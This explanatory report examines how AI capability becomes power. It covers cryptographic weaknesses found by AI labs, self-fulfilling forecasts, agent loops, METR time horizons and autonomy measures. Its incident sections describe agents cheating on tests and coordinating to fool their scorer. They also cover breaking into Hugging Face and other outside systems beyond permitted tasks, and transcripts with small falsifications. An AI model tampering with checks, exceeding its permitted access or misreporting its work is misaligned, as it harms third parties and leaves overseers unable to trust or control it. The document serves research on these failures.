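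Three days later, Anthropic (2026) published a joint statement with OpenAI. Researchers at the two companies had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. The newer US standards don't share these weaknesses. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre had meanwhile learned of the discovery from its US partner through classified channels. Martin (2026) reports in *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* that the centre's chief technology officer, Ollie Whitehouse, called the discovery new and valid but wouldn't name the algorithms.

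| Who | What they knew | Since when |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic and OpenAI | The weaknesses and how to find them | "Recent months" |
| US government | What the companies reported to it | Private talks that began in the summer |
| Britain's cyber agency | That the discovery was real, with details it kept secret | By 3 December |
| The public | That weaknesses exist, but not where or how to exploit them | 2 to 5 December |

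The account of the private talks comes from *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026), which adds that Google had also reported progress, though to a lesser extent. According to VandeHei, the companies haven't cracked encryption but think they plausibly could if they used enough computing power. Their power therefore lies in being able to pursue an attack that other people don't know how to begin.

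The knowledge also let the companies prepare before anyone else knew there was a reason to hurry. Anthropic and OpenAI now plan to finish moving their systems in the first half of 2027. Britain's deadline for the highest-priority systems is the end of 2030, and under a US order from June, government agencies have until 2035 to finish, with earlier deadlines for their most important systems, according to Matishak and Martin (2026), in *Feds*. The companies also had a say in what the public would learn, because they consulted closely with the government on what to disclose and when.

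A secret way to break encryption is more valuable because it also works on old messages. The NSA says that adversaries already collect encrypted information in the hope of decrypting it later. A bank that changes its encryption next year will protect its future messages, but not the copies that a foreign intelligence service has already stored. Someone who learns how to break the old encryption could read those copies long after everyone has stopped using it.

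The power this secret gives the companies is also limited. Whitehouse doesn't expect criminals to be able to exploit the discovery, and he says that post-quantum encryption already protects about 70% of UK internet traffic. VandeHei reports that the Trump administration asked the companies to pause this work, partly because it feared China might steal it, though it is unclear whether all of them paused.

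A model that found a weakness once may find it again for anyone who can question it, so locking away the notes would not be enough to keep the secret. Anthropic and OpenAI say they have tightened security around their most capable models and are adding safeguards to stop them from helping anyone develop new attacks. Publishing the weakness would remove the holder's advantage by giving everyone the same knowledge, including attackers. In July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) disclosed attacks on a proposed signature scheme and on a reduced version of a common cipher, neither of which affected any system in production.

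The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser, who co-founded a company that sells encryption products, supports careful disclosure but opposes slowing the research itself. She argues that mathematical discoveries won't stay inside one country or a few laboratories (Goldwasser, 2026, *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*). Whether a pause helps depends on how rivals would get the knowledge. It helps if they would have to steal it, because there would be less to steal, but it mostly wastes the defenders' lead if they would discover the weaknesses themselves. Two companies made their discoveries separately within months of each other, which supports Goldwasser's view, although both have unusually powerful models and a rival with weaker ones might take much longer.

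### Forecasts that change the outcome

The NSA issued its warning so that people would upgrade their systems and reduce the danger. Other forecasts help cause what they predict. In 1948, the sociologist Robert Merton called these self-fulfilling prophecies, and his main example was a sound bank that fails because its customers believe a rumour that it will.

*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) gave a general mathematical form to the idea that predictions can change what they predict. Machine learning usually assumes that a model's predictions don't affect the data it will later face. In the paper's framework, the data depends on which model people use. A model is *performatively stable* if no other model would have lower error on the data that results from using that model. A model is *performatively optimal* if it has the lowest error when each model is tested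 on the data that would result from its own use. The stable and optimal models can be different.

Suppose a bank has a 10% chance of a run this month if nobody publishes a forecast. When a trusted AI system publishes a probability q, nervous depositors react, and the true probability becomes 0.1 + 0.8q. If the system publishes 0.1, which was correct beforehand, the true probability rises to 0.18. If it corrects the forecast to 0.18, the true probability rises to 0.244. After ten corrections the published figure is about 0.46, and further corrections move it closer to 0.5.

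A forecast is self-consistent if it is still correct after people have reacted to it. Here that means q = 0.1 + 0.8q, so the only self-consistent forecast is 0.5. The bank therefore faces a 10% risk if the system publishes nothing and a 50% risk if it publishes that forecast. Whoever decides whether to publish has a great deal of power over the bank, even with no money in it and no authority over it.

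The forecast of 0.5 is performatively stable. Perdomo and colleagues prove that repeated retraining leads to a single stable point if the world reacts weakly enough to the model, which for squared error in this example means the multiplier on q must be below 1. But 0.5 is not optimal. Once depositors have reacted, the expected Brier score is 0.1 + 0.6q − 0.6q², which is 0.25 at q = 0.5, the worst score for any forecast, and only 0.10 at q = 0 or q = 1. A system trained to minimize its error after depositors react would therefore learn to announce either that a run was impossible or that it was certain. Both announcements would be false, since the true probabilities would be 10% and 90%, and they would score equally well even though the second makes a run nine times as likely.

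Honesty doesn't remove the problem if several forecasts are self-consistent. Suppose depositors stay fairly calm at any forecast below 50%, which leaves a 20% chance of a run, but panic at anything higher, which raises the chance to 95%. Then 20% and 95% are both self-consistent. Either would be exactly right if published, so the system can't choose between them based on accuracy in this sense, even though the choice largely determines whether the bank survives.

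Something has to determine which forecast the system gives, perhaps a setting that an engineer chose for another reason. The expected Brier score is 0.16 for the 20% forecast and 0.0475 for the 95% forecast, because a near-certain event is easier to predict. Training that rewarded low scores would therefore favour the bank run, even if nobody wanted one. A system that began with no goal except accuracy would then be selecting outcomes because they are predictable. Some designers hope to avoid this by training predictors to ignore the consequences of their predictions.

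Real depositors don't follow such neat rules, but the possibility of two outcomes doesn't depend on these particular numbers. In a 1983 model, the economists Douglas Diamond and Philip Dybvig showed that the same healthy bank can survive if its customers expect the others to stay and fail if they expect the others to leave. Deposit insurance helps because customers whose savings are safe have little reason to run.

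Insurance also reduces the forecaster's power. If it cut the multiplier in the first example from 0.8 to 0.2, the self-consistent forecast would fall from 50% to 12.5%, barely above the risk with no forecast. Trust increases that power. Depositors would probably ignore a forecaster with a poor record, so AI systems that match the best humans and that millions of people consult could influence events far more than earlier systems did.

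## How tools, permissions and time to act turn capability into effects

An AI agent can act without anyone reading its output, because the software around the model turns some of that output directly into commands. A forecast of a bank run, by contrast, has no effect until someone reads it. The agent's effects depend on which systems its commands can reach, how often the commands are right, and how many it issues before a person checks them.

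### The agent loop

Suppose an online shop uses an agent to handle complaints, and a customer writes that a £40 kettle arrived broken. The scaffold sends the model the complaint, the shop's instructions and a list of tools. The model replies with a request to look up the order. The scaffold runs the search and adds the result to the model's input. The order is genuine, so the model proposes a £40 refund. The scaffold makes the payment and returns a receipt. The model then writes to the customer and ends the run.

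At every stage the model only produces text. The customer gets the money because the scaffold treats certain text as an instruction to pay, so the shop can program the scaffold to refuse any refund above £50, or to hold it for a manager. This check is more reliable than a sentence in the model's instructions, which the model may misread or ignore. But it covers only payments made through the scaffold's refund process. If the agent can also write and run its own programs, one of them might reach the payment system without going through the check.

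The loop also gives an agent an advantage over a system that writes a plan and stops. A written plan for a drone company has to allow for the chance that a supplier has closed, whereas an agent can contact the supplier and try another if needed. An agent can therefore accomplish a lot without predicting well, as long as its mistakes do little harm and it can detect them.

### What each addition contributes

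Tools determine which of the model's outputs have effects. A search tool lets the shop's agent find an order, and a payment tool lets it change someone's bank balance. Some tools are much broader than their names suggest. A web browser alone gives the agent access to nearly every service with a website.

Credentials let an agent act in someone's name. If an agent uses a shop's credentials to send a request to a payment company, the company receives a valid request from the shop and usually can't tell whether the owner or a model wrote it. The company trusts the request because the shop has earned that trust over years, and the shop is responsible for the results.

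Memory carries information from one run to the next. A model can read only a limited amount of text at once, so the scaffold saves notes and supplies them later. The agent can then work out over a month that one courier breaks most of the kettles. It can also save a false note, for example that a manager has approved all refunds, and act on it for weeks.

Running more copies of an agent, or leaving them unsupervised for longer, multiplies whatever the agent does, including its mistakes. Suppose a very large shop runs 200 copies, each copy makes 30 refunds an hour, and 1% of refunds go to people who shouldn't get them. At £40 each, the shop loses £2,400 an hour. If a manager checks every hour, the loss stops at about that figure. If nobody checks during a 12-hour night, the loss reaches £28,800, although the model, its tools and its error rate haven't changed.

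### Why reliability limits useful autonomy

The arithmetic of O-ring jobs applies to agents too. An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time has the same 37% chance of finishing 100 steps as the workers did, while one that is right 99.9% of the time has a 90% chance. Someone watching a few steps would probably not notice the difference. Over 1,000 steps, the first agent almost never succeeds and the second succeeds 37% of the time.

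If an agent has probability p of getting each step right, and any mistake ruins the job, its chance of completing n steps is pⁿ. The longest job it can complete half the time is then ln 0.5 ÷ ln p steps. Making errors ten times rarer, by raising p from 99% to 99.9%, lengthens that job about tenfold, from 69 steps to 693.

How much autonomy is useful also depends on how much harm a failure would do. A programmer who can test the code and throw away bad attempts may accept an agent that succeeds half the time. A company using an agent to pay salaries would want it to succeed at least 99% of the time. The first agent reaches 99% only on single-step jobs, and the second only on jobs of up to ten steps.

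Error correction makes an agent much more likely to finish a long job. If the 99% agent notices and repairs nine out of ten of its mistakes, only one step in a thousand is left wrong, and it completes 100 steps 90% of the time. Checking along the way also takes much less work than starting again. Suppose a reliable test follows every tenth step, and the agent may redo each block of ten steps once if it fails the test. The chance of finishing the whole job rises from 37% to 91%, and the repeated work adds about ten steps on average.

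Retrying only works if the agent can undo the damage and doesn't repeat the mistake. It can rewrite a faulty program, but it may not be able to recover money it has sent to a thief. It may also fail at the same task every time. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, by the AI evaluation nonprofit METR, reports results for an agent based on GPT-5 on tasks that take a human expert between 90 minutes and three hours. The agent always succeeded on about a third of them, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Even with unlimited retries and a perfect test of whether each attempt worked, it would succeed on only about two-thirds of such tasks.

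### METR's time horizons

METR also publishes the best-known measure of the length of tasks AI agents can complete. Its *time horizon* is the task length, in human working time, at which an agent has a given chance of success. METR pays skilled professionals to do tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and averages the times of those who succeed. It gives each model a scaffold and runs it six times on every task. It then fits a curve relating the model's chance of success to the human time, and finds the task length at which the curve crosses 50% or 80%.

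An agent's 50% time horizon measures how hard a task it can do, so a horizon of two hours doesn't mean that the agent can safely work alone for two hours. Agents are typically several times faster than people on tasks they complete, so a manager who checks an agent once an hour may have to review work that would have taken a person half a day.

In his April 2025 talk *AI Catastrophic Risks & Scientist AI Solution*, Bengio cited METR's finding that the time horizon was doubling every seven months, or roughly tripling each year. He called planning over long tasks the biggest remaining gap between leading models and humans. METR's latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 20 November 2026), presents evidence on tasks relevant to AI research. Citing The Information, Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of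 Human Work* that models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can now complete tasks that take a person about a working week. The time horizon now doubles about every 3.6 months, a tenfold increase each year.

METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon, because measuring one would take many more tasks, including very short ones. Under the step model, if mistakes occurred at a constant rate, an agent with a 50% horizon of 40 hours would have an 80% horizon of about 13 hours and a 99% horizon of about 35 minutes. Real agents don't fail at a constant rate, so the true figures will differ, but an agent that can often do a week's work may still be reliable only on short jobs.

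Cheating is one of several things that make the exact horizons uncertain. When METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, the model exploited flaws in the tests more often than any public model METR had run on the same scaffold. It sometimes extracted hidden information about the expected answers. METR normally counts cheating as failure, which gave a 50% horizon of 11.3 hours. Discarding those attempts gave 71 hours, with a confidence interval from 13 to 11,400 hours, and counting them as successes gave more than 270 hours. METR didn't consider any of these figures a robust measurement.

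The estimates of how long people take to complete the tasks are uncertain too. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, the blogger ErnestScribbler (2026) calculated that a systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would move the time horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Counting people's failed attempts would raise the horizons by 28 to 47%. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, so the trend is better established than any single horizon.

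However, a tenfold increase in the time a task takes humans may not always make it harder for AI by the same amount. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed data on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks taking humans between 2 and 30 minutes were almost equally hard for AI. Going from 3-minute tasks to 30-minute tasks was much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, also a tenfold increase. A period when time horizons doubled quickly could therefore partly reflect the range of tasks the models had reached.

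The horizon also depends heavily on the kind of work. METR (2026) reported in January that horizons for operating a computer by sight were 40 to 100 times shorter than for software, partly because the models perceived images poorly. The November update added tasks that require judgement. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), models were asked to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of them useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

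Ordinary work inside AI companies may be closer to those harder tasks. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares the companies' own data with estimates that extend METR's measure using other benchmark scores. At 80% reliability, the estimated horizons were 33 times as long as the one OpenAI observed internally and 41 times as long as Google's. The comparison mixes different tasks and relies on extrapolated figures, but errors in timing people are unlikely to explain such a large gap. METR warns that its tasks are cleaner than most jobs and that its human testers, like new employees, know little about the project beforehand. An owner deciding how long to leave an agent unsupervised needs figures from their own kind of work.

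### The Navier–Stokes run

Reliable checking can let a large group of unreliable agents do what none of them could do alone. On 8 September 2026, OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the most famous in mathematics. The proof shows that the equations can produce infinite speeds when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. According to Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* (2026), about 10,000 AI agents found the solution in 88 hours. If they all ran the whole time, they did about a century of continuous work in under four days.

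Mathematical proof is an ideal task for this approach, because a computer can check every step and reject mistakes with very little computation. Suppose each agent had only a 1 in 2,000 chance of finding a crucial idea. A single agent would almost certainly fail, but if the agents' chances were independent, there would be a 99% chance that at least one of 10,000 agents would find it. Copies of a model tend to try similar ideas, so the advantage of using many agents is probably smaller than this.

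The work also required very little access to the outside world. Agents can prove a theorem without a bank account, a customer's password or permission to change anyone else's computer. They need computing power, a way to share results and a program that checks proofs. Copies and time let the agents make the discovery, but people controlled its release. It had a great effect on mathematics because OpenAI published the proof, which the company could have read and kept secret.

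The agents' share of the credit is disputed. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says that OpenAI took up the method after hearing about his unpublished work with Levent Alpöge of Anthropic. OpenAI denies having seen that work. If Buckmaster is right, the run is weaker evidence that agents can choose a promising approach, but it still shows how quickly they can carry one out.

### When agents reached further than intended

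The benefits of combining many agents with a trusted check depend on the agents being unable to tamper with the check. In July 2026, a large group of OpenAI's agents put most of their effort into tampering with their check, and ended up attacking Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. In that attack, and in the four incidents during Anthropic's security tests, the developers' computer systems let the agents do much more than the developers had permitted.

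| System | What the developer permitted | What the set-up made possible | What the system did |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents | Security tasks, each in isolation | Contact with other agents and outside systems | Organised a group and broke into Hugging Face |
| Claude Mythos 5 | An attack on a fictional target | Internet access | Published harmful software and entered a security company's database |
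| Claude Opus 4.7 | An attack on a fictional target | Internet access | Attacked a real company with a similar name, copying and deleting data |
| Anthropic's internal research model | An attack on a fictional target | Internet access | Broke into unrelated accounts, then stopped |
| An early Claude Opus 4.6 | An attack on a fictional target | Internet access | Broke into outside systems after failing to abort its task |

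The fullest account of the Hugging Face attack is Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Two of them work at METR and the third at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. OpenAI had started tens of thousands of agents on a security test and unintentionally given some of them impossible tasks. Many of those agents looked for ways to cheat. They found traces of other agents in a shared software store, and one set up a message board. About 1,200 agents joined it and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in five days.

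Within hours, the group worked out how to produce the answers the test asked for. But the agents wrongly believed that the automated scorer would also check how they had obtained them, so they tried to fool the scorer or change the records it would read. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to look for clues about how the scorer worked. About 700 agents took part. Of the 533 active on the board as the attack grew, more than 90% quickly joined in, even though they recognised that the attack was unethical and outside their task.

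The board made the agents more powerful than the same number working separately. One agent acted as a coordinator. Wijk and colleagues sampled 30 others at random and found that nine had received work that traced back to it. Some agents ran experiments that were likely to ruin their own tasks but would give the others useful information. The investigators think a single long-running agent of similar ability probably couldn't have achieved some of the group's results. They also found small falsifications in about 7% of the transcripts they evaluated, so an overseer who relied on those transcripts would have had a slightly wrong account of what the agents did.

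Two weeks earlier, METR had evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol, which later took part in the attack along with an unreleased OpenAI model. METR was somewhat reassured, reasoning that OpenAI was catching and reporting visible misbehaviour and so would probably catch more dangerous tendencies too. But the message board operated for days, so misbehaviour may be caught too late to prevent harm. METR had also warned that a future model with fewer visible problems might have learned to hide them.

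The investigation has limits. Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI and looked mostly at a single week, leaving out related incidents before and after it. OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report, though they say it removed nothing else important to their conclusions. OpenAI had also shut down the unreleased model, so they couldn't question it.

The Claude incidents involved far less coordination. Anthropic reports that each run involved one model working alone for roughly 10 to 34 hours, and that none of the models tried to hide what they had done. The instructions wrongly stated that the models had no internet access, and they did not list the systems the models were allowed to attack. A model could therefore follow its instructions quite closely and still harm a stranger. Anthropic acknowledges that an isolated environment would have prevented this.

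Anthropic now describes the models' behaviour as biased reasoning combined with recklessness in pursuit of the task, and no longer thinks that the false instructions fully explain it. In July it had suggested that the models attacked real systems because they believed these were part of a simulation. Its researchers tested this by restarting the Mythos 5 run from various points and editing the evidence in front of the model. When they made it clearer that the systems were real, the model acknowledged more possible harm, but it didn't meaningfully change its actions until the evidence was unambiguous, at which point it stopped.

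The internal research model stopped its attack of its own accord, but that is only limited reassurance, because the model continued in most runs when Anthropic repeated parts of the incident. Opus 4.7 already recognised that its target was a real company but assumed that the company was part of the exercise. It attacked much less often when the researchers added clues that nobody had authorised the attack.

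### Two explanations of the incidents

*Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?*, a September 2026 paper by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, attributes this behaviour mainly to training. Models first learn to imitate text by people, who have goals of their own. Developers then train the models with reinforcement learning, and afterwards the models act as if rewards were still coming. Bengio uses words like "seek" as shorthand for this, without implying that the models are conscious. Almost any goal is easier to reach with more information and control, so a model may pursue these even if no one directly rewarded it for doing so. Agents whose goals overlap also have a reason to cooperate.

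A month later, Archer and Suhendra (2026) argued in *The AIs Are Not Going Rogue*, an essay in the magazine Noema, that the incidents show the limits of the models' intelligence. They call language models "plot extenders", which continue whatever story the earlier text began. When reality contradicts a person's plan, the person can ask whether the plan still makes sense. Archer and Suhendra think language models can't do this, even with tools or a body, and so treat every surprise as another obstacle within the same plan.

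Bengio's explanation fits the Hugging Face attack better. The agents looked for any way to get a passing score, and pooled their work because a general way to fool the scorer would help all of them. His explanation accounts less well for the agents that sacrificed their own chances for the group. Some of them had little left to lose, because they believed the scorer would disqualify them anyway. Others seem to have been generally inclined to help their peers, which they could have learned by imitating people. Bengio's account allows for that inclination, but reward alone doesn't explain it.

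The idea of plot extension fits the Mythos 5 incident well. During the run, the model kept describing real systems as simulated. When Anthropic showed the same outputs to other instances of Mythos 5 without the earlier text, those instances were much more likely to recognise the outputs as real. All the instances had the same training, so the difference came from the earlier text. But the internal research model eventually rejected its story and stopped, which Archer and Suhendra's strong claim seems to rule out. They could reply that stopping was also a way to continue the text, but then it is hard to see what behaviour could count against their theory.

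Bengio could also explain the Mythos 5 result, since the model in the incident, unlike the other instances, had a task to finish, and recognising that the systems were real would have meant giving up on it. Researchers could distinguish between the explanations by giving a model a long history that describes its surroundings as simulated and a task it can complete only if they are real. A reward-seeking model should start to find reasons to think they are real, whereas a plot extender should keep calling them simulated.

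Anthropic's investigation of the cause doesn't clearly support either side. It found biased reasoning in records of reinforcement learning, but this didn't become more common as training went on, which counts against the simplest version of Bengio's account. Adding more training environments aimed at alignment reduced it. In a simulated repeat of the Mythos 5 incident, that model was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. Bengio warns that such behaviour could become more severe as capabilities grow unless developers change how they train the most advanced models. The lower rates suggest that changes in training can help, but the newer models took harmful actions only after stating, correctly in this case, that their surroundings were simulated.

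## Measuring agency and how much of it is being granted

Anthropic's newer models were less willing to take harmful actions, but training doesn't determine how much a customer lets a model do. Owners *grant* agency when they choose a system's tools, credentials and supervision. A system *shows* agency when it works around obstacles to reach an outcome or acts without asking. A system can show less agency than it was granted, or more. A model with full access to a company's accounts may stop at every step to ask for instructions, while the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face showed far more agency than anyone had meant to grant them.

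Researchers can measure granted agency mostly by reading settings and documents, although access given by mistake won't appear there. To measure shown agency, they have to watch the system act or examine what happens inside the model.

### Levels of autonomy

Engineers graded the autonomy of machines long before language models existed. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces the practice to a ten-level scale for remotely controlled undersea equipment. Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, propose five levels and define each by the user's role. They illustrate the levels with one request for a report on how generative AI has affected the US economy.

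| Level | User's role | How the report gets written |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Operator | The user plans and does the research, and the agent helps on request |
| L2 | Collaborator | User and agent divide the work, and the user can take over any part |
| L3 | Consultant | The agent leads and asks for advice, and the user can comment but not take over |
| L4 | Approver | The agent works alone until it needs a password or a sign-off |
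| L5 | Observer | The agent does everything, and the user can only watch or switch it off |

The model, tools and computer are the same at every level. Feng and colleagues mainly argue that developers can choose an agent's autonomy separately from its capability. A very capable agent can work at L1, and an agent whose only tool is a calculator can work at L5 if nobody checks its calculations. An L5 agent is therefore not necessarily more dangerous than an L2 agent.

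*Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) scores AI systems from 0 to 5 on autonomy, efficacy, goal complexity and generality. Efficacy is how much a system can change its environment, weighted by how much that environment matters to people. Goal complexity is how well it can break a goal into parts and balance them, and generality is the range of tasks it can do. A Waymo self-driving car scores 4 on everything except generality, where it scores 2. ChatGPT-3.5 scores 3 for generality and goal complexity but 2 for autonomy and efficacy, because it could affect the world only through people who read its output.

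They take the efficacy score from a grid. A system with limited effects scores 1 in a simulation, 2 if it acts through people and 3 if it acts directly on the physical world. Each step up in the size of its effects adds a point, and a system that can only observe scores 0. Applying both scales to the hospital's model gives roughly these results:

| Deployment | User's role | Autonomy | Efficacy |
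|---|---|---|---|
| Answering | Operator (L1) | 2 | 2 |
| Approved steps | Operator or collaborator (L1–L2) | 2 | 3 |
| Sealed | Observer (L5) | 5 | 3 |
| Live | Observer (L5) | 5 | 4 |

Feng and colleagues call the user of an L4 agent an "approver". An L4 agent asks the user only when it is stuck or about to do something consequential, so the engineer who approves every step is not an approver in their sense.

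The sealed and live deployments have the same level of autonomy, although only the live one can damage patients' records. Their efficacy scores differ by only one point. The sealed deployment also gets the same efficacy score as approved steps, because near-total control of a sandbox counts as much as moderate influence through people. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel offer the grid only as initial guidance, and it has no obvious place for an agent that changes real computer systems directly, since their physical category concerns tangible objects and their mediated category requires a person in between. The live deployment gets a 4 here because changes to hospital records last and can hurt people.

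Even sorting tools into those that act and those that only observe takes some judgement. For *How are AI agents used?* (2026), a Claude model sorted 177,000 tools this way, and people who checked samples agreed with it 81% of the time.

Goal complexity and generality depend mostly on the model, so they would barely differ between the four deployments. They reflect the model's capability more than the agency the hospital grants it.

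Feng and colleagues also propose certificates that state the highest level at which an agent can operate with given tools in a given environment. To check a level, an outside evaluator would first run the agent alone. If it fell short of a required success rate, the evaluator would add increasing help from a user until it reached that rate. The level assigned depends heavily on the rate required. Suppose an agent completes 70% of tasks alone and 95% when a user approves its important steps. It is an L5 agent if the required rate is 60% and an L4 agent if the rate is 90%. The test measures how much supervision an agent needs to do well, which may be more than its owner will provide.

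### Predicting behaviour from a goal

We can't tell whether a model was pursuing a goal just from knowing that it ran unsupervised for two days. The philosopher Daniel Dennett argued that we are justified in attributing goals to a system when doing so helps us predict its behaviour. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) turns this idea into a number called maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG), which is how much better we can predict a system's behaviour by assuming it has a goal than by assuming it acts at random.

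Suppose a piece of cheese is equally likely to be to the left or right of a mouse, and the mouse runs towards it 80% of the time. A random prediction gives each direction a probability of 0.5. The goal-based prediction assumes that the mouse wants the cheese and has some level of skill, β. At β = 0 the predicted mouse chooses at random, and as β rises it goes the right way more often. The prediction is otherwise as random as possible, so that it assumes nothing beyond the goal and the skill. The measure uses whichever β fits best:

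MEG = max over β of the average of Σ [ln q(action) − ln(1/n)]

Here q(action) is the goal-based prediction's probability for the action the mouse took, n is the number of available actions, and the sum covers all the mouse's decisions. The best fit predicts that the mouse will run towards the cheese with probability 0.8. Its average log probability is 0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.2 ln 0.2 = −0.50, compared with ln 0.5 = −0.69 for the random prediction, so the mouse scores 0.19. A mouse that always reached the cheese would score 0.69, and one that ignored it would score 0.

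A mouse that ran away from the cheese 80% of the time would also score 0.19, because consistent avoidance is just as unlikely to be an accident. Scores add up over decisions, so evaluators can't directly compare scores from tasks of different lengths. Ten separate choices would give the 80% mouse about 1.9, well above the perfect mouse's score on one choice.

MacDermott and colleagues tested the measure in a small grid where a simulated agent had to reach a goal square without falling off a cliff. The agent's score fell towards zero as they made it act randomly more often. The score for reaching the goal also fell when they enlarged the goal area, because reaching an easy target is weaker evidence that the agent was trying to reach it.

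Applying this to a language model is much harder. Any system that always responds the same way looks perfectly goal-directed if its supposed goal is to produce exactly those responses, so scoring a model on its own text reveals very little. Evaluators have to choose outcomes outside the text, and they may choose the wrong ones. If someone had scored the agents in the Hugging Face attack only on whether they solved their security tasks, they might have looked aimless, although they were working hard to fool the scorer. A low score means the evaluator found little evidence of a particular goal, but the system may still have another.

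The calculation also requires running alternative behaviours in the same environment, so a company can't compute a score from its logs alone. The score can change with the situation. For example, an agent that looks harmless in tests might pursue the same goal by different means once it has a bank account.

### Turning agency down inside the model

Looking inside the model might avoid some of these problems. *Regulating the Agency of LLM-based Agents* (Boddy and Joseph, 2025) proposes measuring and adjusting agency through the model's internal activity. It suggests measuring agency separately from intelligence, on three dimensions. Preference rigidity is how consistently a system keeps its preferences from task to task. Independent operation is how far it proceeds on reasonable assumptions instead of asking. Goal persistence is how doggedly it tries new approaches after one fails. All three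 describe the agency a system shows and not the agency it has been granted, so a model could score low on them and still hold the password to a payment system.

The method relies on *probes*. As a language model processes text, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers, and a linear probe is a weighted sum of those numbers that researchers train to detect some property. If the probe works, its weights also give a direction in which to push the numbers to increase or reduce the property. Boddy and Joseph would do this with a slider for each dimension:

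h ← h + αv

In this expression, h is the list of numbers at one layer, v is the direction for a trait such as persistence, and α is the size of the push. A user would set a target between −1 and 1. A second probe would measure the current level, and software would adjust α until the measurement matched the target. An agent for critical infrastructure, for example, might have high persistence but low independence, so it would keep working on a fault but ask before acting on a guess.

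Chen and colleagues had already shown that this technique works for something simpler. They found directions for a chatbot's estimates of its user's age, gender, education and social status, and let users change those estimates from a dashboard. Boddy and Joseph hypothesise that agency has similar directions, but they report no experiments of their own and acknowledge that their approach needs testing.

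They also suggest industry-specific limits and a hard ceiling on agency, above which regulators would prohibit further development or deployment. They compare this to emission standards but don't propose a number. Choosing one would be difficult even if the probes worked, because one unit of α moves the reading by one standard deviation on a set of test scenarios. If one model's readings vary twice as much as another's, the same unit is twice as large a change, so a ceiling of 0.5 could permit quite different behaviour in the two models.

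Goal persistence may also be hard to separate from ability. An agent that finds another way to install a program after the usual way fails is both persistent and competent, so turning the slider down could make it worse at its job. Researchers could test this by lowering persistence and checking whether the agent still solves problems that need no second attempt. A probe might also detect that a text is *about* persistence when the model itself isn't being persistent. Anyone who controls the model can remove the slider, so a ceiling would need inspectors who could examine the version in use.

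### How much autonomy users allow

Field data cover the autonomy agents are granted much better than the agency they show. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) uses data from Claude Code, the company's programming agent, and from customers who build their own agents with its models. A Claude Code turn runs until the agent finishes, asks a question or the user interrupts it. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds. Between October 2025 and January 2026, the length that only one turn in a thousand exceeded rose from under 25 minutes to over 45, before declining somewhat.

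People with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, and those with 750 did so in more than 40%. But experienced users interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for people with around ten sessions. Anthropic concludes that users move from approving each action to watching and stepping in. That is plausible, but people who trusted the agent from the start may also have been more likely to keep using it.

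Anthropic also thinks its models can handle more autonomy than users allow. It cites METR's estimate that Claude Opus 4.5 could complete tasks that take humans nearly five hours with a 50% success rate, though it cautions against comparing this figure directly with running times. The gap between the two is weak evidence, since users who needed a success rate above 50% had good reason to check often. Better evidence is that from August to December 2025, Claude Code's success rate on Anthropic staff's hardest tasks doubled while human interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session, though the product was also improving.

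Anthropic had Claude classify 998,481 tool calls made by customers' agents. About 80% came from agents that appeared to have at least one safeguard, 73% seemed to involve a person in some way, and 0.8%, or about 8,000 calls, seemed irreversible. People appeared to be involved in 87% of calls on the simplest tasks but 67% on complex ones, where mistakes are probably harder to spot.

Claude sometimes detected a person who wasn't there, so Anthropic treats the figures for human involvement as upper bounds, but customers may also review work later, where Anthropic can't see it. Anthropic also can't reliably tell a real financial trade from a simulated one. Nearly half the calls came from software engineering, where people can test the results, so the figures may not apply to medicine or law.

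Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, compare 30 products from many companies using the five user roles.

| Type of product | Number | Typical level |
|---|---|---|
| Chat assistants with tools | 12 | L1–L3 |
| Browser agents | 5 | L4–L5 |
| Business agents | 13 | L1–L2 while a person designs them, L3–L5 once running |

Similar products can grant very different amounts of autonomy. ChatGPT Agent asks before it completes a purchase, while Perplexity's Comet browser goes ahead once the user has made a request. Four of the 30 products run autonomously without a documented way to stop them. Even an L5 user is supposed to have an off-switch, so these products may give people less control than the scale allows for, or their developers may not have documented the off-switch.

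*Defining AI Agents* (2026) states that fully autonomous agents are not yet in operation, which seems to contradict the index, mostly because the two define full autonomy differently. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's top score requires a system that can do all its tasks without oversight. Feng and colleagues' requires only that the user has no part in the work, so even a mediocre agent can qualify if its user leaves it alone.

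The index can't show how common autonomy is, because a product had to be fairly autonomous to qualify. Staufer and colleagues relied on public documents and didn't test the products, and only four of the 30 developers sent substantive comments. They found no public information for 135 of the 240 entries on safety. The index also stops at the end of 2025, and at least one important default has changed since then.

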